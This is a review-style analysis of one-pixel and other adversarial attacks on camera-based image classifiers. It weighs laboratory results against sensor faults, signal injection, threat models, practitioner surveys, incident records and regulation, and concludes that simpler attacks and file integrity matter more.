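Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025), in *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, compared a one-pixel attack with a simulated fault on breast ultrasound pictures. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 network on 17 test pictures that it had labelled correctly. The simulated fault, a single pixel set to black, fooled it on 29. The higher count does not mean that accidents are more dangerous than attacks, because the attack can also set a pixel to black. If both tests used the same pictures, the attack must have missed a pixel change that would have worked on at least 12 of them. The researchers also mapped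 regions in which black pixels changed the label, which suggests that they tried many positions. If a picture counted as fooled when any of these positions worked, the 29 describes the worst position for a dead pixel, not a typical one.

They also measured the network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the answers. Pictures whose label a single pixel could change had higher uncertainty even before the change. A hospital could use this to send doubtful pictures to a doctor, but the check would miss some errors, because a black pixel in certain regions changed the label and lowered the uncertainty.

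### How real defects differ from simulated ones

Defective pixels are usually less extreme than pure black or white. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a review of methods for dating photographs, reports that hot pixels are the most common defect and that several studies found no fully stuck pixels. A hot pixel still responds to light but adds a false signal that grows with exposure time and the camera's sensitivity setting. In one study, only 2% to 3% of defective pixels had reached maximum brightness at a high sensitivity (ISO 1600).

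Good sensors also have few defects. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) tested one sensor intended for astronomy and found 24 pixels that were much too bright or too dark, plus 41 other defects. Some sensors may have a defect rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad pixels on even a one-megapixel chip.

Most cameras correct defective pixels before they produce the finished picture. Sarkar and colleagues point out that smaller deviations in a pixel's value are harder to detect, so the defects most likely to escape correction have the least effect. Cavey and colleagues altered the network's input directly, which bypassed this correction and all later processing, so their results probably overstate the harm from one bad sensor site. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) notes that a defect in the readout components can spoil a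 whole row or column rather than a single site.

Unlike an attacker's sticker, a permanent defect stays in the same place in every frame, so it can cause the same error whenever a similar scene appears, even if it affects only a small share of scenes. Replacing the camera would remove the defect, and retraining the classifier on faulty pictures can reduce its effect. In Cavey and colleagues' tests, such training roughly halved the number of CIFAR-10 errors caused by two faulty pixels.

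Larger faults are easier to study but provide little evidence about the effect of one pixel. The smallest test in *KS(conf)* (2018) turned 1% of the pixels black or white, which would be about 500 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. The networks generally became less confident as the noise increased.

Transmission errors seldom produce a clean one-pixel change either. In an uncompressed picture, one flipped bit changes one colour value by between 1 and 128 steps. In a JPEG file, the same error can make the software misread many of the blocks that follow. PNG files contain checksums that reveal most accidental changes, although some programs ignore the checksums.

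### Interference with light and radio signals

Unless attackers use a precisely aimed image, light gives them little control over individual pixels, because a flickering source can at best control whole rows. Electromagnetic interference can be more precise, but this depends on the type of sensor.

A charge-coupled device (CCD) passes the charge from its pixels through a shared measuring circuit, one pixel at a time. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, showed that interference can change the brightness of individual pixels during this process. They inserted a conference banner into a camera's picture clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the text.

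However, they could not place the pattern reliably, because an outsider does not know when the camera starts reading a frame. The pattern can therefore land anywhere and spread into neighbouring pixels. The method can only brighten pixels and could not reliably control their colour. The researchers ran the tests in a dark box. The signal had no substantial effect from more than 50 cm away, although they expect stronger equipment to increase the range.

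The uncertain position is a serious obstacle for a one-pixel attack. A network input of 227 by 227 has 51,529 pixels. If a bright spot of the right size landed at a random position in each frame, it would hit a particular network pixel about once every 29 minutes at 30 frames a second. Each hit would affect only one frame, and the attacker would not know when it happened. Several vulnerable pixels close together would improve the odds but not remove the problem.

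*GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) overcame two of the earlier limits by adding grey or coloured images to CCD pictures taken in normal light. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* describes work on CCDs as controlling individual pixels "with high precision". Köhler and colleagues are more cautious about their own work, judging that the conditions for reproducing any chosen pattern are unlikely outside a laboratory.

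CCDs are also uncommon in everyday products. Phones, cars and most security cameras use CMOS sensors, which measure the charge at each pixel. Köhler and colleagues tried the same interference on two CMOS cameras and found no usable effect. Later attacks altered CMOS pictures, but much more coarsely. *GlitchHiker*, by Jiang, Ji and colleagues, controlled the position, width and number of glitches on eight commercial camera systems. The rainbow attack produced translucent coloured bands across the picture.

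Bands can still impair detection considerably. In tests on 93 street scenes shown on a screen, the rainbow attack reduced the share of objects found by one YOLOv5 detector from 72% to 51%. It barely affected Faster R-CNN, whose share fell from 74.2% to 73.5%. An attacker who can cause errors with broad bands has little reason to try to change just one pixel.

### The most realistic route

Editing a file just before analysis fits the one-pixel threat model best because it is the only one of these routes that gives reliable control over both the position and the colour of one pixel. The mitosis experiment shows that such an edit can hide a sign of cancer from a ready-made classifier. Digital pathology is an especially suitable target because the software analyses small squares, so each pixel affects the result more than it would in a large photograph.

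The attacker would still need write access at a point after any file check, and a way to query the classifier or a copy of it. An insider or an intruder in a hospital network could plausibly meet these requirements, but the same access would also allow larger and more effective changes. Sensor faults will occur without an attacker, but their position is random and cameras correct most of them. A hospital or manufacturer would address the main risks by protecting files from unauthorised changes and testing classifiers with realistic defects, without treating one-pixel attacks as a separate problem.

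## Threat analyses, practitioner surveys and incident records

An attack that works in a laboratory may still pose little risk, because nobody has a reason to use it or because its success would do little harm. Hamon and Junklewitz start from a standard formula in computer security:

risk = likelihood of an attack × its impact.

An attack's impact depends mostly on the system, including its weak points and what happens when it fails. Its likelihood depends on outside attackers' goals and skills, and on whether the attack is feasible for them. Feasibility depends on how easily the attack can be reproduced and how well it applies to real conditions. One-pixel attacks are fairly easy to reproduce on image files, but the evidence that they apply to real conditions consists mainly of Huang and colleagues' 20 photographs of traffic signs.

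The number of misread signs could depend more on how often attackers choose one-pixel stickers than on how well the stickers work. As an invented example, suppose people try to mislead cars at 1,000 road signs a year, use a one-pixel sticker at 1% of them, and fool the classifier 6.5% of the time, a rough estimate from Huang and colleagues' two success rates. That gives 0.65 misread signs a year (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.065). A better search might double the success rate and therefore the total, but using the stickers at 10% of the signs would raise the total tenfold. Researchers can measure the success rate, but they largely have to guess how many people would attack signs and which method they would choose. Hamon and Junklewitz point out that nobody has solid data on what attackers would gain from fooling sign recognition or what it would cost them.

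Their own trouble with the GRAPHITE patch led them to rate the threat lower, particularly because an attacker might do as well by altering a sign at random.

### Why would an attacker change so little?

Most research on defences assumes an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real products whose attackers would face such a limit, and sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit.

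| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to see any change | No convincing example found |
| The original content must survive | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| The input must carry a certain content | Spam or malicious software |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition |

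In many of these cases, a subtle change would help the attacker, but an obvious one would also work. Pirates, for example, crop a movie heavily or re-record it from a television screen, and their viewers put up with the result.

The one-pixel limit fits none of the rows well. A bright dot is often visible, so it can break the first rule, and an attacker under any of the other rules could change thousands of pixels. Gilmer and colleagues accept that limiting the number of changes can be realistic, and cite earlier work on spam filters as an example. But on a road sign, a large sticker costs hardly more than a small one.

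They also compare altering a stop sign with cruder attacks. An attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light, from any camera angle and after any image resizing, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, likewise said that removing a stop sign is much easier than designing an adversarial example. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over.

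Removing a speed limit sign cannot make a car read 35 as 85, although sticking a printed 85 over the original might. Human drivers would also notice a missing sign and could report it.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied how attackers behave in practice, using data from a security company's phishing detector. The detector uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

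They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Su and colleagues' one-pixel search averaged at least 12,400 queries per small picture. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contest shows that expertise can replace a long automated search. It also shows that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort, because the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first.

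Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

This evidence comes from phishing and spam, where an attacker can try again within seconds at almost no cost. Someone who wants to fool a camera on a road faces different costs and may behave differently. The team answers "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, the calculations behind most adversarial examples.

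### Reasons to take small changes seriously

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle attack can last longer and is easier for the attacker to deny. A road authority will usually replace a missing sign, but a small sticker might stay up for months, and every passing car gives it another chance to work. Even a low success rate per car can therefore matter. If 1,000 vulnerable cars pass each day and the sticker works on 1% of them, it causes ten misreadings a day. But the strip of tape that McAfee stuck on a speed-limit sign was almost as discreet, and it did not depend on a particular pixel.

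Attackers can also reuse a successful attack. The American research organisation MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry describes how an attacker can test an attack once, on a copy of a model, and then use it against many devices that run the same model. Hamon and Junklewitz estimate that an attack on a whole fleet of cars would raise the impact by orders of magnitude.

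This concern applies more to large patches than to one-pixel stickers, which would line up differently with the pixel grid of each car's camera. Intruders who tampered with images through a carmaker's servers could choose exactly which pixel to change in every car, but they would have little reason to change only one pixel.

Attacks are becoming easier to prepare. Hamon and Junklewitz note that standard software libraries now make them available to people who are not specialists in machine learning. Stickers are cheap to print, but finding one that works on an unfamiliar car is harder. Most of the patterns failed in UC Irvine's tests of sign recognition on commercial cars, although the university announced the tests as proof of how cheap and easy sticker attacks are (UC Irvine, 2025).

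Attacks may also improve when their designers account for the camera. Wei and colleagues' patch became much more reliable when they designed it for unfavourable camera settings. Nobody seems to have tried this with a one-pixel attack, which would probably gain less because it has so little to adjust.

A one-pixel search can also help a developer find faults, whether or not anyone would use it as an attack. It reveals small regions that have too much influence on the label, and it shows what a defective sensor pixel could do in the worst position. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to such research, but they criticize papers that present better results on these tests as better security without describing a plausible attacker. They also doubt that a stop-sign classifier is worth having if it resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

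### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build AI systems give some idea of how often attackers have the access they need. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for an early survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four (17.3%) said their AI system had been circumvented, but many of the descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems, such as data breaches. Only three practitioners described evasion, which means fooling a trained model with altered input. One described job seekers gaming a recruitment system. The other two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

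Practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant to their work mostly said that an attacker could not reach the input data, that the attack did not fit their product, or that nobody would have a motive. These answers provide little evidence about cameras in particular, because only about eight of the 139 respondents worked for organisations specialising in computer vision.

In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They asked what access outsiders had and how many queries an outsider could submit, rather than asking about past attacks. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% gave the access required for a black-box attack.

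| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

The standard one-pixel search would fit within the query limits of 17% to 24% of these systems. Cutting the queries to a tenth would not help much, because the search would still need more than 1,000.

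Even these figures probably overstate the opportunity for a one-pixel attack on an online service. The search needs the network's probabilities, and the researchers dropped a planned question about whether systems reveal those probabilities. Many of the systems did not process images. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers work less well against real cloud services than published success rates of over 95% suggest.

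For cameras in public places, the survey may instead understate attackers' access. An engineer could truthfully answer that outsiders cannot send queries to a car's software, even though anyone can put a sticker in front of the car. Grosse and colleagues warn that their survey covers only the routes that practitioners know about. They put its margin of error at about six percentage points, and most respondents came from Europe or North America.

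### Recorded incidents

For their 2023 paper, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. The database does contain demonstrations by researchers, such as McAfee's altered speed-limit sign and Tencent's experiments with a Tesla, including one in which stickers led the car into the wrong lane. The editors later downgraded the Tencent entry, *Incident 159*, to an "issue" because it no longer met their criteria for an incident.

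MITRE's catalogue shows a similar pattern. Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter that sorts the techniques in ATLAS by maturity. The lowest grade, "Feasible", is for techniques that researchers have shown to work. "Demonstrated" requires a successful exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" requires use by an attacker in a real incident. In the July 2026 version, MITRE graded these techniques as follows:

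| Technique | Grade |
|---|---|
| Influencing a model through the physical environment | Demonstrated |
| Optimising an input with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Optimising an input through queries alone | Demonstrated |
| Altering an input by hand, through trial and error | Realized |

The grades fit the argument that real attackers prefer simple methods. But they cover every kind of data, so the "Realized" grade for manual changes does not show that anyone has fooled a camera this way.

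One of the demonstrations came from MITRE's own red team, which attacks systems to test them. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, the team had a valid account with a commercial face-identification service. They built a substitute model, used expectation over transformation to design a pattern on it, and fooled the service with a physical version of the pattern. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists other objects that attackers could use in this way, including printed T-shirts, disguises and laser pointers.

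OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes how Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo's commercial robotaxis to stop by wearing a T-shirt with an unoptimised picture of a stop sign. Nobody was hurt. Gilmer and colleagues had warned about such shirts six years earlier, after finding that many shops sold them.

None of these records describes an attacker who used an optimised pattern against a camera to cause harm, but such an attack could easily go unrecorded. If a car misreads a sign, the driver may correct the error without reporting it, and an investigator may blame dirt, glare or an ordinary software fault. If the attacker used a sticker, it may be gone by the time anyone looks. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose an attack.

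The databases are incomplete. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and had only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Published accounts often left out details of the company and the AI system that would help explain the attacker's motives. The databases also differ in what they count. For example, the OECD's monitor lists the T-shirt stunt, while the AI Incident Database downgraded Tencent's experiments. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a common scheme for classifying AI security incidents, which would make records easier to compare.

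Frequent, harmful attacks would probably have left some trace by now, so the lack of recorded cases is reasonable evidence against them. It does not rule out a few isolated attacks.

### Laws and standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. It explicitly mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which in principle include one-pixel attacks, but it sets no technical test for them. Providers must take measures against such inputs "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this phrase crucial because their 2023 survey showed that many systems do not give attackers the access a particular attack requires.

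Under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

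NIST's voluntary 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning defines types of attack and describes possible defences, but it does not set a minimum level of robustness for products.

Under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, manufacturers rate both the impact of an attack and its feasibility. One of the standard's methods bases feasibility on the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. A one-pixel sticker requires little equipment and only brief access to a sign, but it also requires considerable expertise and a good substitute for the car's classifier. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably rate it as less feasible than covering the sign.

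### Comparing the routes

Success rates measured on image files usually reflect conditions that favour the attacker. A RAND analysis of stealthy attacks on military AI treats digital attacks with full knowledge of the model as the attacker's best case. Hammel said in a 2024 talk that attacks with small perturbations require full access to the model and an input that reaches it with every bit intact. A one-pixel search can work without full access, but a camera rarely delivers the attacker's input to the model unaltered.

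The table compares the main ways to make a camera-based system make mistakes. The evidence column rates how well each way works, not how often anyone uses it.

| Route | Access needed | Strength of evidence | Easier alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited file | Write access between capture and analysis, and a way to query the classifier or a copy | Strong for image files: one pixel changed the label of about 30% of original CIFAR-10 pictures | Swap the picture or change the stored result |
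| Sensor fault | None for an accident; equipment close to the camera for deliberate interference | Moderate for accidental faults, which seldom change a label in simulations; weak for deliberate control of one pixel | Cover the lens or shine a bright light into it |
| One-pixel sticker | Brief access to the object, and a classifier similar to the target | Weak: 5 of 20 indoor photographs, and no published test on a car | Use tape to change a digit, or a larger patch |
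| Large patch | Access to the object or a place beside the road, and usually a similar model | Strong against known models; mixed on commercial cars, where fake signs worked far better than attempts to hide real ones | Cover the sign or put up a copy of another one |
| Projected light | A clear line of sight, a projector or infrared lamp, and the responses of the target or a similar model | Moderate: high success rates on public models, but mainly in dim light for infrared | Cover the sign |
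| Removed sign | Brief access to the sign, and perhaps tools | Very strong: the camera cannot read a missing sign, although a map may still list it | Put a bag over the sign |
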